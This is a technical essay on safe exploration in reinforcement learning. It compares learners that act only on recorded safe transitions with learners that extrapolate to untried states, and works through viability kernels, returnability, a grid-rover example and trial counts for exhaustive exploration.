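# Safe exploration with and without extrapolation from data

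## What safe exploration is and what counts as extrapolation

Safe exploration means gathering data by acting in an environment without entering a failure state at any point during learning. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system (the learner, or agent) learns how to act by acting and observing the results. The learner has to try actions whose results it does not know, or it would never improve. A bad action in a video game may only lose points, but a robot may break or drive into a place it cannot leave.

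*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration among five research problems related to accidents in machine learning. Its main example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods don't distinguish safe experiments from dangerous ones. Epsilon-greedy exploration occasionally picks a random action, and R-max treats any untried action as though it were excellent. Engineers often avoid the danger by hard-coding responses to known hazards. For example, a helicopter's software might override the learner and climb whenever the ground is too close. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubted that anyone could list every way a system running a power grid could fail. They also thought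 that a learner should often be able to predict which actions are dangerous from very little information, just as a person can learn about tigers from a book instead of buying a tiger.

Methods differ a good deal in how far they let a learner rely on such predictions when a wrong one could destroy the learner. Comparing these methods requires defining some terms.

### States, actions and policies

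Researchers usually describe the learner's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what happens next, and a reward. A state describes the situation in as much detail as matters for the future. For a helicopter, this is its position, tilt and speed. At each step the learner picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the learner receives a number, the reward. In a deterministic process, the current state and action determine the next state, s′ = f(s, a). In a stochastic process, they determine only the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions don't affect what happens next.

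A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Many methods find this policy by estimating Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state-action pair (s, a) is the smallest thing a learner can try, and it is often the right unit for describing safety. For example, a helicopter hovering a metre above the ground is safe unless the learner takes an action that tips it over.

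### Safety during learning

Much work on safety in reinforcement learning concerns the final policy. Safe exploration also requires every intermediate policy to be safe, which *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) identifies as the essential difference. This requirement hardly matters when a learner trains in a good simulator, where crashes do no harm, but it matters once learning takes place in the real environment. That includes fine-tuning on the real machine after practice in a simulator, because the learner still faces uncertainty outside the region it knows to be safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) treats poor performance during learning as tolerable, provided that the learner keeps to the safety limit in every episode.

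An experiment in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows the difference between learning to be safe and being safe while learning. A simulated hovering craft had to learn which actions to avoid. Over 20 episodes and 196 recorded steps, it entered the failure set four times, the last time in episode 15. By the end, it had learned a policy that could avoid failure starting from nearly every state where that was possible. This is a good result for learning to be safe, but a craft that nobody could repair would have been lost at the first failure.

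Even "safe during learning" covers claims of different strength. Yang and colleagues want no violation under any outcome consistent with the learner's prior knowledge. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove safety at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, for a user-chosen δ. They object to guarantees that hold only on average, because a single violation may do the damage. Wendl and colleagues limit only an average, the expected sum of costs over an episode. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) gives an upper bound on the probability of failure during training, on the grounds that learning a complex skill with no failures is probably impossible. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, report at least a hundredfold fewer failures than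 established methods on two simulated tasks.

### States that lead to failure whatever the learner does

The failure set contains the states that the learner must never enter. Refusing only the actions that lead directly into it is not enough, because failure can become unavoidable before the learner reaches the set. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour five metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but neither braking nor steering can prevent the crash.

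*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives a model small enough to work through by hand. A spaceship hovers above the ground. States 1 to 4 are heights, and state 5 is a crash. Gravity pulls harder near the ground, and the ship can fire its thrusters at either of two levels or leave them off. In state 4 the ship has not crashed, but all three actions lead to state 5. In state 3, one action keeps the ship up indefinitely, and the other two make a crash unavoidable.

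The viability kernel is the set of states from which a learner can avoid failure forever. In a finite, deterministic world with known transitions, the kernel can be found by crossing out the failure states, then repeatedly crossing out every state whose actions all lead to crossed-out states, until there are no more such states to cross out. In the spaceship model, this removes state 5, then state 4, leaving {1, 2, 3} as the kernel. A state-action pair is viable if it leads into the kernel, so a learner that starts in the kernel and takes only viable actions never fails.

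When outcomes are random, requiring a system to avoid failure forever is often too strict. Eisele and colleagues allow noise of unlimited size, so they count a state as viable if some policy keeps the system out of failure for a set number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

This crossing-out requires knowing where each action leads. A learner without that knowledge cannot tell state 4 from state 3 by looking at them. It learns that a state is doomed either by failing from it or by inferring the danger from other evidence.

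### The need for a way back

A ship in state 3 of the spaceship model can stay up indefinitely but can never climb back to state 1 or 2, so exploration is over even though nothing has failed.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, built their definition of safety on this. A process is ergodic if the learner can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so that no mistake is final. Most theories of efficient exploration assume ergodicity, and most physical machines lack it, since a crashed helicopter does not get up again by itself. Certainty of return is too strict a demand for most environments, so Moldovan and Abbeel ask for a probability. Suppose that somebody recalls the learner at a random moment. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy then brings the learner back to its home state with probability at least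 δ. (A high δ is good here; in the guarantees above, δ was the permitted chance of failure.)

The learner must be able to choose the return policy using what it knows. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the road home from a certain state is different on each. A way home exists on either map, but the learner would not know which road to take, so Moldovan and Abbeel count going to that state as unsafe.

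They first tried the definition on grids of squares with heights from 1 to 5, where the learner can drop down any ledge but climb only one level at a time. In one layout, a step east was safe with probability 0.8, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would have blocked the way back. They then simulated a rover on terrain data from a 2-kilometre by 1-kilometre area of Mars, allowing moves on slopes between 45 degrees down and 5 degrees up. An ordinary explorer got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of uncertainty, by 3,214. The safe explorer reduced it by 7,680 at δ = 0.98 and by 35,975 at δ = 0.70. The safety requirement therefore sped up exploration, although among the safe explorers the less cautious ones learned more. The rover in the crater was undamaged, so by the standard of the viability kernel it had not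 failed.

Returnability means that the learner can get from a state back to the certified set without failing, where the certified set contains whatever the method currently treats as safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, admit a new state to this set only if the evidence puts it above a safety threshold, the learner can reach it in one step from the set, and a path of safe states leads back. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the reachability and return conditions to moves with random outcomes. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) illustrates the danger of exploring without such conditions with a pendulum that can swing only one way. The pendulum cannot turn back, so by the time it detects an obstacle, it is bound to hit it.

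The condition is stricter than viability. If the learner can stay safe forever inside the certified set, then every state with a safe path back to that set is also viable. But some viable states have no such path. For example, if the certified set in the spaceship model consists of states 1 and 2, state 3 is viable but has no way back to the set.

### What counts as extrapolation

Turchetta and colleagues need to determine whether a state is safe before the learner visits it. This requires extrapolation, which here means concluding something about an untried state or action from data on others. The definition is deliberately broad and includes an inference from one spot to the spot right beside it. Statisticians often reserve the word for predictions beyond the range of the data and call a guess between two measured points interpolation. That distinction is of little use for safety, because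 a crevasse can lie between two solid patches of ground as easily as beyond them.

Looking up a record of what happened is not extrapolation, and neither is using a fact supplied in advance. But a method can start from a pure record and still extrapolate. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the learner's knowledge is a list of the transitions it has made. The method extrapolates when it uses this list to work out the possible outcomes of an action in a state where the learner has never taken it.

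A method can extrapolate without a dynamics model, which is a learned predictor of the next state from the current state and action. For example, Heim and colleagues use a model-free method that estimates how many viable actions will remain after each state-action pair, without predicting the next state. Their estimate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untried point a predicted value and an uncertainty, so what the learner finds at some pairs changes its estimates for pairs it has never tried. They state that they cannot guarantee safety until the estimate has converged.

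Neural networks do the same with less warning. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a network called a safety critic to estimate the chance that an action will end in failure, now or later. Its training target is

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)],

where I(s) is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and E is the average over what comes next. Risk thus flows backwards from failures to the actions that led to them. The critic first trains in a setting where failures are tolerable, and it has to see unsafe pairs there. Afterwards it vetoes risky actions in new tasks. The method contains no dynamics model, and its whole purpose is to carry a judgement over to situations the learner has not met. Doing without the model can even help: in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic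 and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a critic that judged state and action together held up better under changed conditions than one that judged states alone and relied on a fixed dynamics model, because that model no longer matched the real dynamics.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how badly extrapolation can fail, though they studied rewards rather than safety. They use "extrapolation error" to mean the unrealistic values that a learner gives to state-action pairs absent from its data. They trained one learner with a model-free algorithm on a simulated hopping robot and gave a second learner the same algorithm and data, but no chance to act for itself. The second did clearly worse in every trial. When the data came from an expert, the second learner soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken, because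 its network overrated them, and it failed to learn the task. A learner that acts for itself can correct an overrated action by trying it and getting less reward than predicted, but if it has overrated the action's safety, it makes that correction only by having an accident.

Using a model does not imply extrapolation either. In a deterministic world, a table of observed transitions correctly predicts the next state for every state-action pair it contains, and it makes no prediction for any other pair.

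### A rover on a grid

Suppose a rover has landed in a field of 20 by 20 cells, each one metre square. These 400 cells are its states. It can move one cell north, south, east or west but cannot leave the field, and each move always takes it to the intended cell. Every cell s has a safety margin g(s) that does not change over time, such as the steepest tilt the rover can stand minus the tilt of the ground there. The rover can measure g only in the cell it occupies. Cells with g below 0 make up the failure set, and entering one ends the mission.

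The rover is given the grid and its own moves, but all it is given about g is that nine cells, a 3-by-3 block around the landing point, have margins of 0 or more. These cells are the safe seed, the states known to be safe before learning starts. Without a seed, even the first position might be unsafe, and Turchetta and colleagues call the goal hopeless unless the learner starts somewhere safe. The set-up is a simplified version of theirs and of the one Murali and colleagues use. Both combine a finite set of states, known moves and an unknown safety function with a threshold.

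Since the moves are known, one visit to a cell settles whether every later move into it is safe. The rover therefore tests cells rather than individual moves, and 391 cells lie outside the seed. It can also undo every move, so it can always retrace its path, and every safe cell it enters is both viable and returnable. This would not hold if there were a ledge that the rover could drop down but not climb. The remaining question is what the rover may conclude about g in a cell it has never visited.

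### Two positions

One answer is that the learner should treat as safe only what it has tried. The rover then stays on cells where it has already stood. Its record of those cells holds however g behaves elsewhere, so this approach requires no assumption about how the ground varies from one cell to the next. Fujimoto and colleagues offer support from the related problem of learning from fixed data, where they show that in a finite deterministic process, a policy that uses only the state-action pairs in the data has no extrapolation error. Heim and colleagues repeat a warning that also supports this position, that a safety guarantee is only as good as the model behind it. If the learner needs more options, it has to test new items one at a time, preferably where a failure would do little harm.

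The opposing answer is that a learner has to judge things safe before it tries them. Moldovan and Abbeel call the ability to learn about state-action pairs before visiting them critical for safety. For the rover, a comfortable margin in one cell is evidence about the next, so it can certify the neighbour, step there, measure, and continue outwards from the seed. *ActSafe* (2024) applies the same reasoning to whole policies. Data from policies known to be safe reduce the learner's uncertainty until it can infer that others are safe too. Yang and colleagues prove that once a safe zone is as large as the learner's knowledge allows, it cannot grow unless data from inside it provide information about the outside. People who take this position accept that they must assume some regularity in the world. Wendl and colleagues, for example, assume limits on how fast and how intricately the dynamics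 can vary, which lets their learner generalise from limited data. They also give it a cautious policy to fall back on when a new action looks too risky.

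## Repeating only what has been tried: what the guarantee covers

A learner that treats only what it has tried as safe needs to know more than which actions did no harm. A harmless action can still lead to a state where the learner has never tried anything, and so has no action it can treat as safe.

1. After every move, record the state s, the action a and the next state s′.
2. Find the largest closed set of recorded pairs. A set of state-action pairs is closed if it contains no failure states and every pair in it leads to a state for which the set contains at least one action.
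3. In each state, choose only among the actions that the closed set contains for that state.

To find the largest closed set, the learner starts with all recorded pairs that involve no failure state. It then deletes every pair whose next state has no remaining action, and repeats this until no such pairs are left. The same procedure finds the viability kernel when applied to the full transition rule instead of the record.

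Suppose a vehicle drives from A to B to C to D, and its engineers then switch it off. The record contains no action at D, so the learner deletes the move from C to D. That leaves no action at C, so the learner also deletes the move from B to C, and then the move from A to B. The closed set is now empty, even though all three moves were harmless. If the vehicle had driven back to A the same way, all six moves would form a closed set. One recorded step of standing still at D would also have kept the first three moves in the set.

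### The proof and its three conditions

Suppose the closed set contains an action for the learner's current state, and the learner takes that action. The world is deterministic and has not changed, and the learner has identified its state correctly, so the next state is the one in the record. Because the set is closed, that state is not a failure state, and the set contains an action for it too. The same argument applies at every later step, so the learner never fails.

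The proof doesn't rely on distance, smoothness or any similarity between states. It also shows that every state in the closed set is viable, but it doesn't guarantee returnability, because a closed set can include a one-way step from one loop of states into another.

The learner can still improve its behaviour inside the set. If two recorded routes cross, it can follow one to the crossing and then switch to the other, which may produce a route nobody has driven. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a finite deterministic process, Q-learning (a standard method for estimating Q) restricted to recorded pairs does at least as well as the policy that gathered the data, starting from any state in the data.

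Calling a learner of this kind "safe by design" means that what did no harm before will do no harm again, provided that the world is deterministic, unchanging and fully observed. The proof fails if any one of these conditions does not hold.

If outcomes are random, the recorded next state is only one of those that could have followed. An action with a 1% chance of failure has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without one. More trials make a failure-free record less likely, but no finite number rules it out. Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, say that computing safe sets from data is trivial for a deterministic system, but that the same strategies cannot be used for an uncertain one.

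If the world changes, the record may be out of date. Ice that carried a rover in the morning may break under it in the afternoon. The procedure therefore depends on each place staying as it was.

If the learner cannot fully observe its state, two states may look the same. A rover might climb a slope safely with a cool motor but stall on it with a hot one. If its record lists only the position, both climbs count as the same state-action pair. Measurements may also be wrong. Murali and colleagues assume that every reading of the safety function contains random noise, so one reading above the threshold doesn't prove that a state is safe.

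Outside grids and board games, a record of exact states may never apply. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, argue that a learner in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Engineers can round positions and speeds to a grid so that states recur, but this is already extrapolation over a short distance, because it assumes that everything inside one grid cell behaves alike.

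### Why the safe region cannot grow

The proof applies to a learner that already has a closed set, and does not show how to enlarge that set. Yang and colleagues worked out what enlarging it would require. They represent the learner's knowledge by an uncertain model f̂, where f̂(s, a) is the set of all next states that the learner cannot yet rule out for the state-action pair (s, a). They assume that this set always contains the true next state.

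A set Z of state-action pairs is a feasible zone under f̂ if every state in Z satisfies the safety constraint and, for every pair (s, a) in Z, every state in f̂(s, a) is also a state in Z. This is the definition of a closed set with "the recorded next state" replaced by "every next state that is still possible". The maximum feasible zone under f̂ is the union of all such zones.

Their expandability theorem gives the exact condition for growth. A zone Z can grow under f̂ if and only if there is a further set of pairs ΔZ, outside Z, such that

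- every state in ΔZ satisfies the safety constraint, and
- for every pair (s, a) in ΔZ, all the states in f̂(s, a) are states of Z or ΔZ.

So the learner may add new pairs only if it is certain that they lead back into the old zone or to other pairs added at the same time.

Corollary III.1.1 of the paper concerns a learner that has already reached the maximum feasible zone, Z, under a model f̂₁. Suppose that Z can grow under a revised model f̂₂. By the theorem, the learner can add some set ΔZ under f̂₂. It could not have added ΔZ under f̂₁, or Z would not have been the maximum. So for some pair in ΔZ, f̂₁ must include a possible next state that lies outside both Z and ΔZ, and f̂₂ must exclude it. The zone can therefore grow only if, for some pair outside the zone, the learner has ruled out an outcome.

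A learner that must not fail acts only inside the zone, so all its data come from there. Without extrapolation, it learns from trying a pair only where that pair leads, so f̂ stays the same outside the zone and the zone never grows. The learner therefore never leaves its safe seed, which is what it could certify before it started.

For the rover on the 20-by-20 grid, the unknowns are the safety margins rather than the moves, but the outcome is the same. Any unvisited cell might be a failure state, so the zone can't include a move into one. The rover can keep driving around its nine starting cells, but it will never enter the other 391, even if the whole field is flat.

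Yang and colleagues conclude that the environment must have some form of continuity. They assume a limit on how fast the transitions can change between neighbouring pairs, and base an exploration algorithm called SEE on that assumption. The corollary requires less than continuity. Any known link between pairs inside and outside the zone would be enough, such as the knowledge that "north" has the same effect in every cell. Information about the outside could also come from a map, a camera or a person. The corollary rules out growing the zone only when there is neither a link nor an outside source. Yang and colleagues also call safe exploration "almost impossible" when the environment model is completely unknown.

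### Heaven or Hell

A learner in a safe seed can at least stay where it is. In a simpler and worse situation, which Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, the learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which.

No algorithm can solve this, because two worlds can be identical except that the results of the two actions are swapped. The learner has the same evidence in both worlds before its first choice, so it picks the first action with the same probability p in each. It therefore ends up in Hell with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of these is a half or more.

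If the learner also has a third action that is known to be safe, such as doing nothing, it can avoid Hell. But to do so it has to give up Heaven, because any untried action could lead to either, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, calculate how much reward this caution gives up. In each round of their model, the learner sees an input and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner can extrapolate somewhat, because the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and committing is known to earn a positive reward at one familiar input.

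In the proof, every input lies at distance T from the familiar one, and there are T rounds. Take L = 1 and T = 1,000. Committing always earns 1 in a good world and 1 − 1,000 = −999 in a bad one. Both worlds fit everything the learner knows, and it learns nothing more by abstaining. If it never commits, it misses out on 1,000 in the good world, and if it commits even once, it loses at least 999 in the bad world. When the two worlds are equally likely, it falls short of the best possible total by at least 499.5 on average, whatever it does, and this shortfall grows in proportion to T. So even a learner that is allowed to extrapolate can be unable to avoid a large shortfall if every input is too far from what it knows.

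### Exhaustive exploration and zero failures

Exhaustive exploration means trying every state-action pair, or every one that can be reached. If any reachable pair leads to failure, a learner that explores exhaustively will fail, so exhaustive exploration is safe only in environments where the learner needs no safety precautions.

One trial may be enough to cause unlimited damage. Liaw and Plaut consider a case where very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance from the familiar input is infinite. They prove that in this case, for some reward functions, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss. Standard algorithms for this type of problem take the same risk when they begin by trying every option once.

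Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a related result for a much wider class of worlds. They studied learners whose expected reward eventually approaches the best possible from their current position, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, because an untested course of action might always turn out to be better. They proved that any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner is either destroyed or ends up with no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

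The theorem assumes that no course of action gives nearly the maximum reward forever, since a learner that found one could stop exploring. It describes what happens in the limit of infinite time and doesn't estimate how soon it happens. It also covers only learners that must do well in every computable environment, so it doesn't apply if the designer requires less. It still undermines the common hope that a learner which explores thoroughly enough will eventually be both safe and optimal. Under the theorem's definition of optimality, a learner caught in a trap counts as optimal because nothing better is available from inside the trap.

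A designer who wants the learner to go beyond its seed must therefore supply something besides the learner's own safe experience. Plaut and colleagues sort existing guarantees by whether they assume that all errors are recoverable, that the learner has prior knowledge, or that it can get help. Their list could also include data gathered elsewhere.

The most common choice is to tolerate failures. Many theorists assume that the learner is reset after each episode, or that the process is ergodic, so that no mistake is final. Others compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues object that, by this standard, a learner that enters Hell counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

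Data from elsewhere, such as the data first used to train the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, allow a learner to learn from accidents that happened to somebody or something else. Prior knowledge can be an exact rule for which actions are catastrophic, or a policy known to be safe, such as the fallback policy of Wendl and colleagues. The fallback policy must take over while switching to it can still keep the learner within its safety limit. A mentor can show the learner what to do in a state it has not encountered.

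Some of these supplements make extrapolation unnecessary, while others help only with extrapolation. A complete list of dangerous actions covers every case, so the learner need not extrapolate. The limit on change that Murali and colleagues assume helps only if the learner uses it to draw conclusions about states it hasn't visited. A mentor can be of either kind, depending on how often the learner asks for help. If it asks in every new state, it need not extrapolate, but if it asks only sometimes, it must judge which new states are similar enough to old ones to act without asking.

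### Do methods that stay within safe data avoid extrapolation?

Several published methods keep the learner within recorded data or a region already known to be safe. They resemble the closed-set procedure, but most rely on more than it does.

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, come closest to repeating only what has been tried. Their method is for a machine that repeats one task from the same starting point, such as a car driving to a fixed destination. It builds on model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Because it plans only a few steps ahead, such a controller can steer the machine into a state from which no acceptable plan exists. To prevent this, they collect every state from earlier successful runs into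 a "sampled safe set" and require each plan to end in this set.

The proof that the controller never runs out of plans resembles the closed-set argument. Suppose the current plan ends in a recorded state. After the controller carries out the first step, the rest of the plan is still valid, and the controller can extend it with the action that followed that recorded state in the earlier run. That action leads to another recorded state, so there is always a next plan. The method needs one successful run to start, and Rosolia and Borrelli suggest that a race car could get one by following a path very slowly.

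In one simulation, a car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target. The initial run took 39 time steps. The next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16, and later runs were no faster. The car could improve faster than one limited to repeating recorded state-action pairs from a single run, because only the last state of a plan has to be in the sampled safe set and the states before it can be new.

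These new states are safe because of the model. The proof assumes that the planning model and the real system are identical, so the controller knows exactly where an untried action will lead. The method therefore doesn't extrapolate, but it needs the exact dynamics in advance, which is a strong requirement. In another example, the controller doesn't know the car's acceleration limit and estimates it while driving. The controller then extrapolates, because it uses an estimate from past moves to predict moves it hasn't yet made.

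In a later paper, Rosolia and Borrelli deal with random disturbances, which break the simple proof. They assume that the system is linear and the disturbances are bounded. Their safe set contains every state that any permitted disturbance could have produced during earlier runs, together with all the states in between (the convex hull). Adding the states in between is extrapolation. It is justified because, in a linear system, a weighted average of two states and their actions leads to the same weighted average of the results, apart from the disturbance. The safety constraints must also be convex, so that a point between two permitted points is itself permitted. Together, these assumptions rule out an unsafe region between two safe states. Computing the exact set takes so much work that they also give a practical version, which approximates it from simulated runs with randomly sampled disturbances.

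Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, aim to train a learner without a single visit to an unsafe state. They separate the policy that acts during training from the policy being learned. A fixed "behaviour policy" π_b, which they assume stays within the safe set, gathers all the data. It need not be good at the task, but it must be random enough to try a variety of safe actions. From these data, the learner estimates Q using the target

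y = r + γλ ln Σₐ π̃_b(a | s′) exp(Q(s′, a)/λ),

where r is the reward, γ is again the discount and π̃_b is a slightly smoothed version of the behaviour policy. (At the end of an episode, the target is just r.) Ordinary Q-learning would use the highest Q-value in s′, even if it belonged to an action that nobody had tried. Here each action counts in proportion to how often the behaviour policy would choose it, and a larger λ keeps the learner closer to that policy.

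Safety during training thus depends entirely on the behaviour policy. Lim and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice. They wrote the behaviour policy by hand and gave zero probability to every action that leads into a hole. The learned policy did better than the behaviour policy. The learner did not have to extrapolate about safety, because the designers had already built the locations of the holes into the behaviour policy.

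Lim and colleagues' other test was CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and they counted any tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. CartPole has far too many possible states for a hand-written table, so they trained a neural network to imitate an ordinary controller, adding randomness so that it would explore. The network has to extrapolate to choose actions in states where it never saw the controller act, so its safety is an assumption.

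In another version, the network imitates a fixed set of safe recordings. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not strictly guarantee safety" if the network acts, because it may give some probability to behaviour outside the recordings. They therefore train entirely from the recordings, without letting the learner act. This makes training safe, but the learner gathers no new data.

The finished policy has no such protection, because the smoothing in π̃_b gives every action a small positive probability, including actions the behaviour policy never takes, and the formula for the learned policy preserves this. In the CartPole tests, the trained policies exceeded 9 degrees in a smaller share of episodes than rival methods for most levels of performance, but that share was not always zero. When the actions were continuous and only recorded data was available, the method became too cautious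 and performed poorly. Lim and colleagues note that some rival methods benefited from extrapolation.

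## What exhaustive exploration costs in trials and failures

If a designer can tolerate some failures, the learner can try everything. Suppose 20 of the 400 cells in the rover's field (5%) are unsafe. With known moves, the rover has at most 400 cells to try (391 without the seed). Entering an unsafe cell ends the mission, so a full survey may lose 20 rovers, each starting with the records of those before it. It may lose fewer, because no rover can reach a cell behind a barrier of unsafe cells.

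If the rover doesn't know where its moves lead, it has to try state-action pairs instead, and there are 400 × 4 = 1,600 of them. A crash after driving east from one cell is then no warning against driving north from another, even if both moves end in the same crater. An unsafe cell has up to four neighbours, so 20 unsafe cells can cause up to 80 failures. (The 80 pairs that start in unsafe cells never get a trial, because no rover survives to make one.)

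### When outcomes are random

These counts assume that one trial shows whether a pair is safe. When outcomes are random, one harmless trial is only weak evidence of safety, so the learner has to repeat it. If a pair fails with probability p on each trial, independently of earlier trials, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Say the designer wants 95% confidence that a pair fails less than once in 1,000 tries. If it failed at least that often, the chance of n failure-free trials would be at most 0.999ⁿ. So n must be large enough to bring this down to 0.05:

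0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2.

The pair therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. All 1,600 pairs together need about 4.8 million trials. At one trial per second, a rover would take 55 days, not counting the driving between trials.

Quality engineers call the formula the success run theorem and write it as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence and R is the reliability. In two less demanding cases from Jose (2023), it takes 22 failure-free samples to be 90% confident of 90% reliability, and 59 to be 95% confident of 95% reliability.

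The 4.8 million trials give 95% confidence in each pair's result separately, but not in all 1,600 results at once. If every pair had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about 80 of them would still pass. To be 95% confident in all the results at once, the designer can divide the permitted 5% error equally among the pairs, which raises the requirement to 10,369 trials per pair, or 16.6 million in total.

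The test also rejects many pairs that are safe enough. A pair that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a pair must fail no more than about once in 58,000 trials.

The totals are so large because a learner that doesn't extrapolate can't use 2,995 safe trials of one move as evidence about any other move. They grow in proportion to the number of pairs, which itself grows quickly. If the rover also had ten possible battery levels that affected its moves, every total would be ten times as large.

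### R-max

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, set out what became the standard algorithm for exploring exhaustively. It needs to know the largest possible reward, R_max, and works as follows when the learner has no opponent:

1. Start with a model in which every state-action pair leads to an imaginary state that pays R_max forever.
2. Find the policy that would earn the most over the next T steps if this model were true, and follow it.
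3. Record where each trial leads. Once a pair has had K₁ trials, replace its imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies, then plan again.

R-max assumes that untried state-action pairs give the maximum reward, so it heads for them whenever it can reach them soon enough to benefit, without having to decide separately whether to explore. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that over any T steps, its policy either earns an average reward within α of the best possible or tries an insufficiently tested pair with probability at least α/R_max. Because the number of pairs is finite, the exploration must end. R-max may leave some pairs untried, but only if using the pairs it already knows earns nearly as much reward as its optimistic model predicts.

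In a deterministic world, one trial per state-action pair is enough. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives a limit of S × A × T steps for this case, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the length of an episode. For the rover with unknown moves and episodes of 40 steps, the limit is 64,000 steps.

The guarantee requires far more trials when outcomes are random. In the original proof, K₁ is at least (4NTR_max/ε)³, where N is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With N = 400, T = 40, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ trials of each pair, a worst-case figure that nobody would use in practice. Later algorithms have much better bounds, which *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares. For S states and A actions, the bound for R-max grows with S²A, and the best of the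 others with SA. The bound for Delayed Q-learning, a model-free method, also grows with SA, so learning without a model still requires testing the pairs one by one.

R-max rates each of the 80 fatal moves on the rover's field as highly as any other untried move until a rover makes it. Brafman and Tennenholtz thought their results mainly interesting for ergodic worlds, where an agent can recover from any mistake. They also judge a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. If a crashed rover earns nothing from then on, every policy scores 0 by this measure, so every policy meets a guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best one.

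### Finding every unsafe action

A designer may need only a list of the unsafe actions, which is easier to find than the best policy. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies this problem for a row of slot machines, the usual setting for choices that don't affect later ones. Each pull of machine a does damage with an unknown probability μₐ.

Suppose that only machines that never do damage count as safe. The learner pulls machines at random and discards each one the first time it does damage, so it never discards a safe machine. An unsafe machine that does damage with probability μₐ per pull lasts 1/μₐ pulls on average. The expected number of pulls of unsafe machines, later called the exposure, is therefore at most the sum of 1/μₐ over the unsafe machines, however long the learner continues. By contrast, a learner looking for the machine with the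 highest reward has to keep returning to inferior ones, and the number of such pulls grows without limit.

Treat the rover's 1,600 pairs as machines, and let 80 of them fail once in 1,000 tries while the rest never fail. The expected exposure is at most 80,000 pulls. The number of failures is 80, because each unsafe machine does damage once and is then gone. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, also bound the expected time to find all the unsafe machines. With K machines, M of them unsafe and each of these doing damage with probability at least μ_low, a learner that picks evenly among the remaining machines needs at most

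(1/μ_low) · (M + (K − M) ln(M + 1))

pulls on average. For the 1,600 pairs, this is about 6.8 million.

The learner can't tell when it has finished, even though the expected time is finite. A machine that has never done damage stays on the list whether it is flawless or has just been lucky. To set a deadline, the designer has to know μ_low and can't learn it from the trials. If μ_low is 1 in 1,000, the method finds all 80 unsafe pairs within 27 million pulls with 95% probability. If some unsafe pair actually fails only once in a million tries, that deadline is far too early.

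### The sequential test and the safe actions it discards

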